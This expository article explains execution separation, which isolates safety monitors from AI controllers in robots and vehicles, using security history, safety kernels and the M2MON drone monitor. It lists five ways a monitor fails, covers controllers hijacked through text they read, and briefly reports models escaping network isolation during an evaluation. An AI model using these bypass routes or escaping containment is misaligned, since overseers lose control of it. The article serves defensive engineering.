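# Execution separation: giving safety enforcement higher privilege than the AI controller in robots and vehicles

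## What execution separation means in a robot or a vehicle

Execution separation means running the mechanism that enforces a robot's or vehicle's safety limits where the AI controller cannot interfere with it. The AI controller is the learned, or otherwise unverified, software that proposes the machine's next action, such as a speed, a steering angle or an arm movement. A second component, the monitor, checks those proposals or the state of the machine, and can block or replace the proposals. In the full version of the design, all commands to the motors, brakes or rotors must also pass through the monitor. When the monitor intervenes, a fallback controller that is simple enough for engineers to trust takes over. Engineers can analyse a braking circuit or a few hundred lines of code more thoroughly than a large learned controller, so it helps if safety depends on the simpler part.

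### One command, from the policy to the wheels

The iw.hub is a compact warehouse robot that steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, let several learned navigation policies drive it around a test facility. Each policy is a neural network. Five to eight times a second it takes in a camera image, a short stretch of route and the current speed, and it puts out six numbers, of which the robot uses two: a forward speed v and a turning rate ω. An adaptor program forwards the pair to the robot's base, where the two numbers have to become wheel speeds. For wheels a distance d apart the textbook conversion is

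v_left = v − ωd/2 and v_right = v + ωd/2.

Suppose the operator wants the robot never to drive faster than 1 m/s. The easiest way is to add one line to the policy's own program, between the network's output and the outgoing message, that replaces any speed above 1 m/s with 1 m/s. Such limits are common. For example, a clamp in the ordinary control loop limits the simulated warehouse robot in *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) to 0.50 m/s.

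Such a clamp works only while the rest of the program works correctly. The same program contains the neural network, the library that runs it and the code that decodes the images, and a memory error in any of these can overwrite the clamp's limit. A software update can remove the clamp, and an attacker who takes over the program also controls the speed limit.

The safety check can run in a separate program, so that a crash in the policy's program doesn't stop it. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, includes a *Collision Monitor* that filters velocity commands between the controller and the base. It reads the sensors directly instead of using the planner's map of obstacles. If more than a set number of obstacle points fall inside a zone around the robot, it stops the robot or cuts its speed by a set percentage. Another mode slows the robot so that any collision stays at least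 a chosen number of seconds away. But the monitor still runs on the robot's ordinary processor, and the Nav2 developers state that it therefore offers no hard real-time safety certification. It also can't prevent another program from sending commands directly to the base.

Industrial machines usually also carry dedicated safety equipment. ABB fits its mobile robots with safety laser scanners and a safety PLC, a programmable controller built for protective functions. The zone that the scanners guard changes with the vehicle's speed and load. Omron includes forward and reverse speed limits among the rated safety functions of its LD robots. According to the *LD Platform Peripherals Guide* for the same robots, an independent safety system reports certain overspeed faults to the firmware that controls the robot.

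The iw.hub also has a safety laser scanner, and the trials give some idea of how often such a device may have to intervene. On a course of static obstacles, a policy that had never trained on the facility triggered 20.6 protective stops per trial, while the robot's conventional navigation software triggered none. The most successful learned policy averaged 1.5 stops per trial across four scenarios. Both policies still hit things on the obstacle course, at 0.28 and 0.24 collisions per trial, so the scanner did not protect against every kind of accident. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) states that a complex component must still meet some of the safety requirements itself unless the monitor can intervene in all of its failure modes. Abi Hana and colleagues accordingly list compliance with ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, among the steps that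 remain before production use.

### Privilege and the one-way relation

These arrangements differ in privilege, which is what the hardware or operating system lets a piece of software read, change, stop or start. The processor executes every instruction in a mode that sets some of these limits. Applications run in user mode, where the processor blocks instructions that would reconfigure the machine, such as those that switch off interrupts. The core of the operating system runs in kernel mode, where those instructions work. Many chips also have a more privileged mode for a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines.

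Privilege levels also control access to memory. Each time a program accesses an address, the hardware looks it up in a table that only more privileged software can edit, and the access fails if the address isn't there. The same rule applies to most devices, because software commands them by writing to particular memory addresses (memory-mapped I/O). A program can turn the wheels directly only if its table includes the motor driver's addresses; otherwise it has to send its request to a program that has them.

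A program's privilege doesn't depend on how capable it is. A policy may do nearly all of the driving with hardly any privilege, while a monitor with high privilege almost never acts.

Execution separation means that the monitor can observe, stop and overrule the AI controller, and may send it notices, as Omron's safety system does, but the AI controller cannot inspect the monitor's memory, end its process or cancel its decisions. The speed clamp inside the policy's program does not meet this requirement. A monitor that runs as an ordinary program might partly meet it, but that depends on the accounts and permissions the installer has set up, which are a weak basis for safety.

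*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a rover that comes much closer to execution separation. A hypervisor splits the onboard computer into two domains, one for the neural networks and the other for sensing, actuation, the monitor and the fallback controller. The networks' outputs therefore have no physical effect until software in the second domain acts on them. The paper also describes a version built around an inverted pendulum, and reports that in both cases the design coped with unsafe behaviour from the AI components.

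### Older names for the idea

"Execution separation" is not an established term, but several fields have older names for the work behind it. Computer security has privilege separation and the reference monitor, a checker that is always invoked, resistant to tampering and small enough to analyse completely. Control engineering has the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a trusted fallback. It also has runtime assurance, which *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) defines as monitoring a learning-enabled controller and switching to a trusted backup outside an operating envelope. In the same vocabulary, a "safety filter" changes the proposed action as little as possible. Car engineers speak of a safety cage, a safety envelope or the actuator/monitor pattern, where "actuator" means the complex software, not a motor. *Robotics-Inspired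 Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses "assured autonomy" for the policy of letting a capable controller run only while monitors certify that the system is in a region where safety conditions can be enforced.

Simplex, runtime assurance and the safety filter describe what happens when the machine gets into trouble, and a designer could implement any of them inside the AI controller's own program. The reference monitor and privilege separation determine who can interfere with the checker, but not what it should check for. A robot needs both. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the two traditions and draw the same lesson from each, that the decision has to sit outside the authority of the component it governs. They use the term "execution boundary" for the last point at which something can still deny an action before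 it has an outside effect. *Physical AI* (2026) has perhaps the most convenient term, "intervention authority", for who or what can modify, reject or replace an action.

### What has to work

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the enforcement to hold. A part is called trusted because the enforcement depends on it, whether or not it is reliable. It belongs to the base if the robot could exceed 1 m/s when that part misbehaves in the worst possible way. When the clamp is inside the policy's program, the base includes the image decoder, the library that runs the network, the graphics driver and the whole operating system. In the rover, the base excludes the networks and their libraries but still includes the hypervisor, the monitor, the fallback controller and the drivers for sensors and motors. It also includes the processor, the sensors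 and the brakes, which no arrangement of software can remove from the base.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratories where AI directs the experiments, describes its safety kernel as a trusted computing base that checks operating limits, invokes simulations of the planned step and gives final authorisation. If the kernel relies on a simulation's result, the simulator is also part of the trusted computing base, and simulators are usually large.

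Keeping the AI controller out of the base takes two kinds of isolation. Spatial isolation prevents one component from reading or changing another's memory, code or devices. Temporal isolation puts a known limit on how long one component can delay another. Without temporal isolation, a policy that cannot alter the monitor may still keep the processor so busy that the monitor runs late. On the iw.hub, average processor load was 81.5% while a learned policy was navigating. Nav2's monitor takes four to five milliseconds to process a typical laser scan, during which a robot at 1 m/s moves up to half a centimetre. If the monitor first had to wait 200 milliseconds for the processor, the robot would travel another 20 centimetres before braking began.

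Aircraft designers faced this problem decades ago. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, describes the traditional layout, in which autopilot, autothrottle and flight management each had its own computer system, so faults tended to stay where they arose. When such functions share a computer, partitioning has to provide that containment. The software that does this is often a separation kernel, a name that *High-Assurance Separation Kernels* (2017) applies to a family of small system cores, including embedded hypervisors, that keep partitions apart in both space and time. Safety also requires that a failure in one partition not cause failures in others, as *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) explains.

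### Three grades of threat

How strong the isolation must be depends on how the AI controller might behave. The mildest assumption is that it makes mistakes but does not work against the monitor. It might misjudge a gap, freeze, or meet a kind of shelf that was missing from its training data, like the policy that set off twenty protective stops in a trial. Even this assumption justifies separation, because a bug can accidentally corrupt memory or monopolize the processor.

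A controller that an outsider has hijacked is a harder case. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collects 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to August 2026, and notes that an attacker may not need to touch the motor controller, because manipulating information that the model relies on can be enough. For instance, the model may correctly read text in the robot's surroundings but wrongly treat it as an order. Filtering the language is not sufficient, because an instruction without a harmful word in it can still lead to a hazardous motion, as *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes. A separate monitor helps here because it checks the motion, whatever the reason for it. It does not help against every hijacking, however. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) treats safety and authorisation as separate tests, and an action can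 pass one while failing the other. For example, a robot could carry a pallet to a thief's van while staying within its speed limit.

The most demanding assumption is that the controller itself works around its limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models under internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into outside systems. Whether a robot faces anything similar depends on what its controller can do. The iw.hub's policy outputs six numbers and cannot open a file or start a program. But robots increasingly run language models that write code and call tools, and for those the assumption is harder to dismiss.

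*Governable AI* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car designed for execution separation. A gateway computer stands between the AI system and the sensors, steering, motors and brakes, and the AI has no direct access to any of them. A terminal outside the vehicle digitally signs the rules that the gateway enforces. The paper claims that even an extremely intelligent AI that actively attacked the mechanism could not gain direct control of the car. This holds only if the gateway's software is sound. That software includes a complete operating system, all of which is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

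### Five ways for a monitor to fail

A monitor can be bypassed if a command reaches the motors by a path that does not run through it. A fault or an attacker can alter its code, limits or settings. It can be delayed, so that the right decision arrives too late for braking to help. It can be misinformed, so that it applies correct logic to false readings. It can also be switched off while the machine keeps running.

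Giving the monitor more privilege than the AI controller directly addresses the risk that the monitor will be altered or switched off. It prevents bypass only if it extends to every device and wire that can move the machine, and it prevents delay only if the isolation covers timing as well as memory. It does very little against misinformation, because a monitor that relies on a blocked or spoofed scanner will let the robot keep driving, however well the monitor is isolated from the AI controller.

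## The security principles behind it

The three properties of a reference monitor come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force. In the early 1970s the Air Force wanted to keep secret and unclassified work on the same computers, shared by people with different clearances. Until then it had mostly cleared every user for the most sensitive file on the machine, and guarded the building and the communication lines. Anderson explained that this would no longer be enough because the attacker could now be a legitimate user at a terminal, with permission to write and run programs.

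Existing computers could not withstand such a user, because their designers had expected only accidents. Every known team of friendly attackers had broken into the system it was testing. Anderson put little faith in such tests, because a failed attack would still leave the system's security unknown. He also saw little chance of securing a finished system if its designers had not planned for security.

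An AI controller is in much the same position as Anderson's user. It is allowed on the robot's computer and runs there all day, but its developers can't list in advance everything it will try to do.

Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which checks every attempted access against a table and blocks whatever the table does not allow. The table has a row for every user or program and a column for every file, program and device. Each cell lists the permitted operations, such as reading, writing or executing.

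The mechanism that does this must be tamperproof, because a program that can alter the checker can alter its result. It must also always be invoked. Anderson concluded that if some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamperproof and open to complete analysis. So a calibration tool that can drive a robot's wheels without the monitor's approval belongs to the trusted computing base, even if technicians rarely run it. Finally, the mechanism must be small enough to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works in every case or that nothing can bypass it, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

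Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended the check, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the checker didn't help, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and penetration exercises had already shown that it could not protect itself.

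The concept also assumes that the system knows who each user is, that other measures protect the equipment and the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Anderson thought hardware faults had little effect on security in practice. A robot's designer can't assume the same about safety, since a worn brake or a dirty scanner can cause an accident without any attacker.

### Five principles for building a checker

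Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, collected eight design principles because no one knew how to build a large system without security flaws. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look. They also distinguished protection from preventing mistakes, because a control that a program can deliberately bypass may prevent many accidents but has little value against an attacker. The speed clamp inside the policy's own program is such a control.

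Economy of mechanism means keeping the design as small and simple as possible. Normal use exposes many bugs, but normal users don't attempt forbidden actions, so a flaw in the code that blocks those actions can go unnoticed for years. Someone has to find it by reading the code line by line, which is practical only if there isn't much code. The same applies to a robot's monitor if it rarely needs to intervene.

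Fail-safe defaults mean that the checker refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate, which a user soon reports, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions usually lets something through and may go unnoticed. If a robot's scanner dies, the rule "stop if the scanner reports an obstacle" lets the robot keep driving, but the rule "move only while a working scanner reports a clear path" stops it. The principle assumes that refusal is safe, which is usually true for a file and often true for a warehouse robot, but not for an aircraft.

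Complete mediation requires checking every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A robot's surroundings change too, so a monitor that approved 1 m/s in an empty aisle cannot reuse that approval after someone has stepped into it.

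Under least privilege, every program has only the authority it needs for its job. This limits the damage an error can do and reduces the number of programs an auditor must examine after a privilege is misused. If only the monitor can write to the motor driver, an investigator tracing how a forbidden command reached the wheels can start with the monitor.

Least common mechanism, the fifth principle, is perhaps the easiest to overlook in a robot. Any mechanism that users share is a possible path between them, and a fault in it affects them all. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore preferred to give each user a separate copy of a library function instead of putting one shared copy in the operating system. In a robot, a monitor and an AI controller may share a camera driver, an image decoder or a map of obstacles. If the decoder fails, the AI controller may steer towards a person just as the monitor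 stops detecting that person.

Saltzer and Schroeder also list "separation of privilege", meaning a lock that needs two keys. Bank safe-deposit boxes often work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. Once different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock. The later term "privilege separation" has a different meaning, which is splitting one program into parts with different authority. In the OpenSSH remote-login server, for example, a small high-privilege process performs the few operations that need that privilege, while a low-privilege process handles untrusted data from the network.

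Execution separation is mainly an instance of privilege separation. It also works like a two-key lock as long as the monitor can only approve or refuse, because the machine moves only if the AI controller proposes a movement and the monitor permits it. But if the monitor can also steer a vehicle to the side of the road, it can move the vehicle without the controller.

### Protection rings and the separation kernel

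A processor needs only one bit to distinguish user mode from kernel mode. Multics, a time-sharing system of the 1960s and 1970s, extended this distinction to eight levels of privilege. Schroeder and Saltzer (1971), in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings*, describe the levels as concentric rings, with privilege decreasing from the centre outwards. The processor checks every reference across a ring boundary in hardware. A program can call a more privileged one and receive the result without going through the operating system's supervisor, so the protection adds little delay.

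A robot with such rings could run the monitor in an inner ring and the AI controller in an outer one, which gives the one-way relation that execution separation needs. But because rings put all software in a single order, anything further in than the monitor, such as a network driver, can interfere with it, and anything in the same ring may be able to as well. Rings therefore help only if the inner ones hold very little software.

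In *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby (1981) proposed removing most of that software from the centre. Security kernels of the time enforced one policy on the whole system, and some ordinary functions could not work under it. For instance, a program that managed the printer queue needed to read secret files and then delete less secret ones, which the policy did not allow. Designers therefore exempted such programs, but then had to verify them together with the kernel and had no adequate method for doing so.

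Rushby proposed designing a system as if each function had its own computer, connected to the others by a few known wires. This idea led to the separation kernel, which reproduces that arrangement on one processor by giving each function its own compartment. The kernel only keeps the compartments apart and carries messages along permitted channels, while trusted programs in some of the compartments make the security policy decisions. A robot designed this way would have the AI controller in one compartment, the monitor in another, and a single channel between them for proposals.

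The design also makes clear what someone has to prove about the kernel. Let X be the state of the real, shared machine, and let view_A(X) and view_M(X) be the parts of that state that belong to the AI controller's compartment and the monitor's. Suppose that an operation by the AI controller changes the machine's state from X to Y. Rushby's first two conditions, with the names changed to fit a robot, are:

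view_A(Y) = op_A(view_A(X)) and view_M(Y) = view_M(X).

Here op_A is the effect that the same operation would have on a private computer. The first equation means that the AI controller cannot distinguish the shared computer from a private one. The second means that the controller's operation changes nothing in the monitor's compartment. Four more conditions cover input and output devices and the choice of the next operation.

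These conditions describe total isolation, but the AI controller still has to send its proposals. Rushby's solution is to "cut the wires" for the proof by treating the shared memory that carries the proposals as two separate pieces, one for each side. If the compartments are then completely isolated, the shared memory was the only channel between them.

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in England had already built a separation kernel for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer. It occupied only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. Each compartment had a fixed area of memory and its own devices. The designers banned direct memory access, in which a device reads or writes memory without passing through the processor's memory protection. They also left out scheduling, so a compartment kept the processor until it gave it up voluntarily. Rushby considered the lack of scheduling a reliability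 issue rather than a security issue, since the whole machine served one purpose. In a robot it would be a serious defect, because it leaves the monitor without temporal isolation. Newer kernels such as seL4, which has machine-checked proofs, also use a small core to isolate components.

### From security to physical safety

A security kernel prevents leaks and a robot's monitor is supposed to prevent collisions, but each is a small component meant to guarantee something about the whole system, no matter what the rest of the software does. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the kernel approach carries over from security to safety. He concluded that a kernel can give rigorous guarantees against certain faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not. He made no such claim for faults of omission, in which the system fails to do something it should.

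Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out Rushby's argument in two conditions. First, the kernel must control every variable that appears in the safety rule. Second, nothing that happens outside the kernel may make the rule false. In symbols, if op is the set of all operations inside and outside the kernel, op\* the set of all sequences of such operations, and P the safety rule, then

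for every α in op\*, P(α) holds.

A speed limit can meet both conditions. If only the kernel can access the motor driver, and the kernel refuses any command above 1 m/s, no sequence of operations by the AI controller can send the motors a faster command. This guarantee covers only commands, so gravity may still pull the robot down a steep ramp faster than its motors drive it.

However, a kernel that only accepts or refuses commands cannot enforce a rule that requires braking. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s towards a person 30 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, so braking must begin within two seconds. If the AI controller freezes and sends nothing, the kernel has no command to refuse, and the vehicle hits the person. The formula leads to the same conclusion, because the set op\* includes the sequences in which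 no component ever requests braking, and a rule that requires braking fails for some of them.

Designers can sometimes turn an omission, such as failing to brake, into an action that the kernel can block. If springs apply the brakes and the motor can run only with a permission that expires every tenth of a second, the AI controller must keep requesting permission to keep the vehicle moving. The kernel can deny a request, and if the controller freezes, the vehicle stops. This works for machines that are safe without power, such as most forklifts and lifts, but not for a drone in the air.

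### A surgical device, a reactor and a traffic light

*A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) applied Rushby's idea to applications too large to verify as a whole. Its kernel enforces safety policies independently of the application and has to work alongside software of unknown quality. Some earlier designs called "safety kernels" only offered protective services, which helped if the application used them properly. Wika and Knight's kernel instead controls access to all the devices, as they explain in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*.

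They collected real safety policies from two machines at the University of Virginia: 42 for an experimental brain surgery device and 43 for a research reactor. The surgical device moves a small magnet through the brain with six superconducting coils and tracks it by X-ray. Some of the policies demand much more than a refusal, as a few examples show.

| Policy | Machine | What enforcement takes |
|---|---|---|
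| Requested coil current stays between −100 and +100 amperes | Surgical device | Refuse a command |
| X-ray source stays off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on again | Surgical device | Refuse an early command |
| Control rods move out no faster than 1.5 mm per second | Reactor | Refuse a command |
| Coil currents go to zero if the magnet moves faster than 2 mm per second | Surgical device | Issue a command |
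| Control rods shut the reactor down if power exceeds 125% of the maximum | Reactor | Issue a command |
| Regulating rod adjusts at least once per second | Reactor | Notice a missing command and supply one |

Another reactor policy requires the reactor's state to respond when an operator changes the controls. No kernel can guarantee that, since the response depends on the physics and the equipment, so software can only detect when the reactor has not responded.

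Knight and Wika sorted the policies into twelve categories and chose the six closest to the operation of the devices for their prototype. In the dissertation *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), Wika reports that the kernel could feasibly enforce a significant set of such policies, even when certain components failed, and that a tool could generate the kernel's source code from a written specification of the policies. This evidence of feasibility comes from two case studies, and the prototype leaves the other six categories to be enforced by other means.

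Ammann's traffic-light kernel is smaller, but the paper shows the reasoning in full. The software around the kernel may do anything it likes, such as respond to waiting cars or give way to an ambulance, but it can change a light only by calling the kernel. The kernel maintains four rules:

- In normal operation, at least one of any two conflicting directions has a red light.
- A red light changes only after conflicting directions have been red long enough for the junction to clear.
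- A yellow light stays on for its full set time.
- After an error, the lights flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes.

Ammann left out the minimum green time. Cutting a green light short is inconvenient but not dangerous, and an approaching ambulance may require it.

Traffic lights of the time already had a separate hardware unit that checked the controller's outputs. It could detect a short circuit, which the kernel could not, but it had less information about the individual junction. Its fixed minimum for yellow and the following all-red period combined was 2.6 seconds. If an engineer had set four seconds of yellow and two of all-red at a fast junction, the hardware would allow a change after five seconds, but the kernel would block it. Ammann recommended having both.

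The kernel would also have caught a fault in a published traffic-light program, which switched one direction from green to red without a yellow phase. But Ammann's proofs are informal sketches, and they cover the specification, not the program. The definitions of two data types are swapped in the program excerpt, so it would not compile as printed. The rules also don't cover omissions. A controller that leaves the main road on green forever satisfies all four rules, while drivers in the side street wait. This is acceptable for a traffic light because doing nothing is usually safe.

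### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) formalized the limits of such monitors. It considered any mechanism that watches a program step by step and terminates it when the next step would break the policy. This class includes reference monitors, security kernels and firewalls.

Such a monitor observes only the current run up to the present moment, so it must evaluate each run on its own. It cannot allow a beginning that breaks the policy on the grounds that later steps might correct it, since the program might stop first. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. From these constraints, Schneider showed that a halting monitor can enforce a policy only if every violation shows up in some finite beginning of the run, a "finite prefix", that no later steps can correct. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety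 property, although it need not concern physical safety.

"The robot never commands more than 1 m/s" is a policy of this type, because the first command above that speed completes a finite prefix that violates it. "The robot eventually returns to its charger" is not, because the robot could still return after any finite time away. "An observer cannot tell from the robot's route which patient it has visited" is not either, because the monitor would have to compare that route with those the robot would have taken on other visits.

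Even some safety properties can't be enforced this way. Schneider's example is the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The monitor can detect a violation as soon as the time is up, but it can't prevent one by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, since a halted program takes no more steps. A rule that a vehicle must begin braking within 200 milliseconds of detecting a person has the same problem as the limit in seconds. If a monitor terminates the AI controller after 199 milliseconds, the vehicle keeps moving and the deadline still passes.

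When several halting monitors watch the same program, together they enforce all their policies. A designer can also replace a policy that is hard to check with a stricter one that is easier to check, because any behavior that satisfies the stricter policy also satisfies the original. However, a stricter policy can prevent a robot from doing useful work that the original allowed, and the strictest policy, which forbids every action, prevents all of it.

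### Monitors that insert actions

Schneider also considered monitors that can notify the program of a forbidden step and let it substitute another, as an alternative to terminating it. He found that this option does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later studied monitors with more freedom, which they called edit automata. An edit automaton reads the program's proposed actions one at a time and can let an action through, suppress it, or insert actions of its own. This lets it enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, it can hold back the steps of a purchase until it has seen the payment, and then release them all together.

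Holding actions back in this way is seldom possible in a moving vehicle, because a steering command that was right half a second ago may be wrong now. A more basic reason machines need the power to insert actions is that halting the software still leaves the machine in a physical state that has consequences. If the motor driver holds its last command after the program stops, a car travelling at 10 m/s continues at that speed. If it cuts the power, the car coasts. A drone that loses rotor power at a height of 20 metres hits the ground about two seconds later at roughly 20 m/s. The designer therefore always has to choose what the machine does when it is told to stop.

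For a drone, the monitor must suppress the dangerous command and insert others that keep the aircraft level and bring it down, which is the job of the fallback controller. The monitor must also be able to act when the AI controller proposes nothing, as in the braking example. An edit automaton that responds only to proposals would do nothing in that case. The designer can solve this by including clock ticks among the events the monitor reads, so that a tenth of a second without a proposal triggers a response.

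The ability to insert actions makes Anderson's requirements harder to meet. The code that generates these actions joins the trusted computing base, and landing a drone takes more code than comparing a number with a limit. Monitors also become harder to combine, since one may brake while another steers to avoid the same obstacle. A monitor's own faults can also do more harm. A vehicle's monitor that wrongly brakes hard on a motorway may cause the car behind to run into it, whereas a user loses some work when a security monitor wrongly halts a program.

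## Controlling every path to the motors and brakes

To follow Anderson's rule that no access may skip the check, a robot's designer must find every route by which software can turn a motor or release a brake, and place the monitor on each one.

### How a command reaches a motor

Software commands a motor by writing numbers to the memory addresses of registers, small storage cells in the electronics that drive the motor. On a typical drone, one register sets the length of the pulses that go to a rotor's speed controller. Longer pulses make the rotor spin faster, so a program speeds it up by writing a larger number to that register's address. The register responds the same way whichever program writes to it, and it keeps the number until the next write.

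Other motors sit on a separate circuit board and receive their orders as messages over a bus, a set of wires that several devices share. A computer also sends these messages by writing to registers, in this case the bus controller's. But the bus adds more paths to the motors, because every device on it can send messages too. On the CAN bus, which is standard in cars, an ordinary message identifies its contents but carries no proof of its sender. *M2MON* (Khan, Kim and colleagues, 2021) surveys nine attacks on unmanned vehicles, including one that exploits this weakness by having one of a car's computers impersonate another. A monitor on one computer cannot control what the others send, which is one reason the *Governable AI* design puts a gateway between the AI and the vehicle's devices.

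A speed check in the navigation program covers only the commands that program sends. A calibration tool, a diagnostic console or a hijacked radio driver can make the same register write if the hardware allows it. Small flight computers usually do, because the operating system and the applications often run together in privileged mode to save the time of switching modes.

Cameras, network adapters and graphics processors use direct memory access to copy data while the processor does other work, and these transfers bypass the processor's memory protection. A program barred from writing to the motor's register might therefore still change it by setting up a transfer to that address. A device that can start transfers on its own could also overwrite the monitor's limits in memory. This matters for learned controllers because they often run on graphics processors.

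The usual remedy is an input/output memory management unit (IOMMU), which checks each device's memory accesses against a table, much as the processor checks a program's. Many larger processors have one, but Khan and colleagues list its absence among the constraints on small embedded systems. They also considered TrustZone, an ARM chip feature that divides a system into secure and non-secure parts, but found that most vendors did not support it on the bus, where support is needed to cover every device.

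### M2MON, a monitor below the operating system

M2MON is a reference monitor that checks register writes on drones. Khan and colleagues built it for the 3DR IRIS+, a commercial drone that runs the ArduPilot flight software on NuttX, a real-time operating system. Originally, all of NuttX ran in privileged mode, so a flaw anywhere in its 3,114,206 lines of code could give an attacker control of every device.

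Khan and colleagues moved the operating system, NuttX, and the flight software into unprivileged mode and gave privileged mode to a new microkernel, whose only task is to check access to devices. Adding the monitor to NuttX as another service would have been simpler, but every flaw in NuttX would then have put the monitor at risk.

M2MON relies on the memory protection unit, a circuit that can block unprivileged code from using chosen ranges of addresses. ARM's specification for this family of processors confines all device registers to two such ranges. M2MON blocks both ranges completely, including addresses with no device, so its designers don't need a perfect list of devices. To use a register, the flight software calls the monitor, which checks the request against its rules and then performs the access itself. Only privileged code can change the protection unit's settings, so the flight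 software can't lift the block.

The block also covers the registers that control direct memory access, so the flight software can't set up a transfer without calling the monitor. But to stop a harmful transfer, the monitor would need a rule about where the data may go. None of the attacks in the evaluation used direct memory access.

Interrupt handlers made the design harder. These are short routines that the processor runs as soon as a device signals, for example when a timer expires or a radio message arrives. They use device registers constantly, and in unprivileged mode each use would require a switch into the monitor and back. Khan and colleagues moved the handlers back into privileged mode for speed, but had the compiler build a sandbox around them, in four parts:

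- Device addresses are fixed by the hardware, and programmers write them directly into the code. The compiler finds these addresses and replaces each access with a call to the monitor.
- Where a handler calculates a memory address while running, the compiler adds an instruction that sets one bit of the address to zero. That bit is one throughout the monitor's memory, so the result can never point there.
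- Where a handler would jump to a calculated location, the compiler substitutes an explicit list of permitted destinations.
- The return addresses of the handlers' functions go into the monitor's memory, where a faulty handler can't overwrite them.

The handlers contain only 48 indirect memory references that need sandboxing, compared with 21,836 in the whole system. Sandboxing all of them would have slowed the drone considerably and enlarged the trusted computing base. Sandboxing only those in the handlers made the handlers about 30% larger and the complete program 0.04% larger.

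The sandbox has a gap because the compiler examines one source file at a time and misses device addresses that a handler obtains from another file. Khan and colleagues found no such case in ArduPilot and suggest analyzing the whole program to close the gap. The compiler also becomes part of the trusted computing base, since an error in the checks it adds could let a handler access the monitor's memory.

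### What the small monitor costs

The microkernel has 3,422 lines of code, about a thousandth the size of NuttX. It enforces no rules until someone adds them. A firewall adds 353 lines, a sensor check 605 and the emergency response 647, so a drone with all three would rely on about 5,000 lines of trusted code. These counts leave out the board support package, the code that adapts the software to a particular circuit board. A small team could still read all of this code, which would be impractical with the three million lines in NuttX.

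Khan and colleagues measured the slowdown with ArduPilot's own suite of flight tasks. On average, the tasks ran 8.85% slower with the bare microkernel, 10.25% slower with the sensor check, and 16.59% slower with the firewall. The firewall figure is the most relevant because the firewall provides most of the protection. Only one task missed its deadline, and it also missed it on the unmodified drone.

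A single register access through the monitor took 28 microseconds, including 24 to search for a matching rule. The time stayed constant up to 64 rules and then rose steeply. One task began to miss its deadline at about 80 rules, but the evaluation needed fewer than 20 rules. The processor was too slow for complex rules, such as those based on machine learning.

### Eight attacks and a parachute signal

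The firewall relies on the regularity of flight software, which reads the same sensors and writes to the same outputs in much the same order every cycle. M2MON records these accesses during normal operation, and engineers use the record to derive rules about which addresses the software may use, in what order and how often. Khan and colleagues report that these rules, together with the sensor check, defend against eight of the nine attacks in their survey. The ninth, an impersonation attack on a car's CAN bus, did not apply to the drone.

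| Attack | What the monitor checks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing the clock that schedules tasks | Writes to the timer after start-up | Refuses the write |
| Redirecting interrupts to other code | Writes to the interrupt settings | Refuses the write |
| Replacing program instructions in flight | Writes to a debugging unit | Refuses the write |
| Interfering with the gyroscope | Commands to the sensor | Detects a forbidden command |
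| Interfering with the barometer | Order of commands to the sensor | Detects a command out of order |
| Replaying recorded radio commands | Rate of radio input | Detects replays longer than three seconds |
| Faking GPS signals | Number of satellite data messages in three minutes | Detects 10 or more, against a normal maximum of 8 |
| Causing false sensor readings | Agreement with other sensors and earlier readings | Argued from other research |

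The first five rules are hard to evade because each attack requires an access that the rule forbids. The last three are statistical, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might evade them by staying within the normal range. For the last attack, they cite other researchers' results with similar sensor checks instead of testing their own, so their tests cover seven attacks.

The rules may also be too strict, because a legitimate action that never occurred during recording looks like an attack. Khan and colleagues tried all the flight and fail-safe modes and found that only the pattern of radio input changed. That is encouraging for this drone, but a learned controller that uses its devices less regularly would be harder to profile. The rules may be too loose because the access list names forbidden addresses and permits the rest. Khan and colleagues also describe a list that names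 permitted addresses and blocks the rest. It would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults and could stop unforeseen attacks, but it would take more time and memory.

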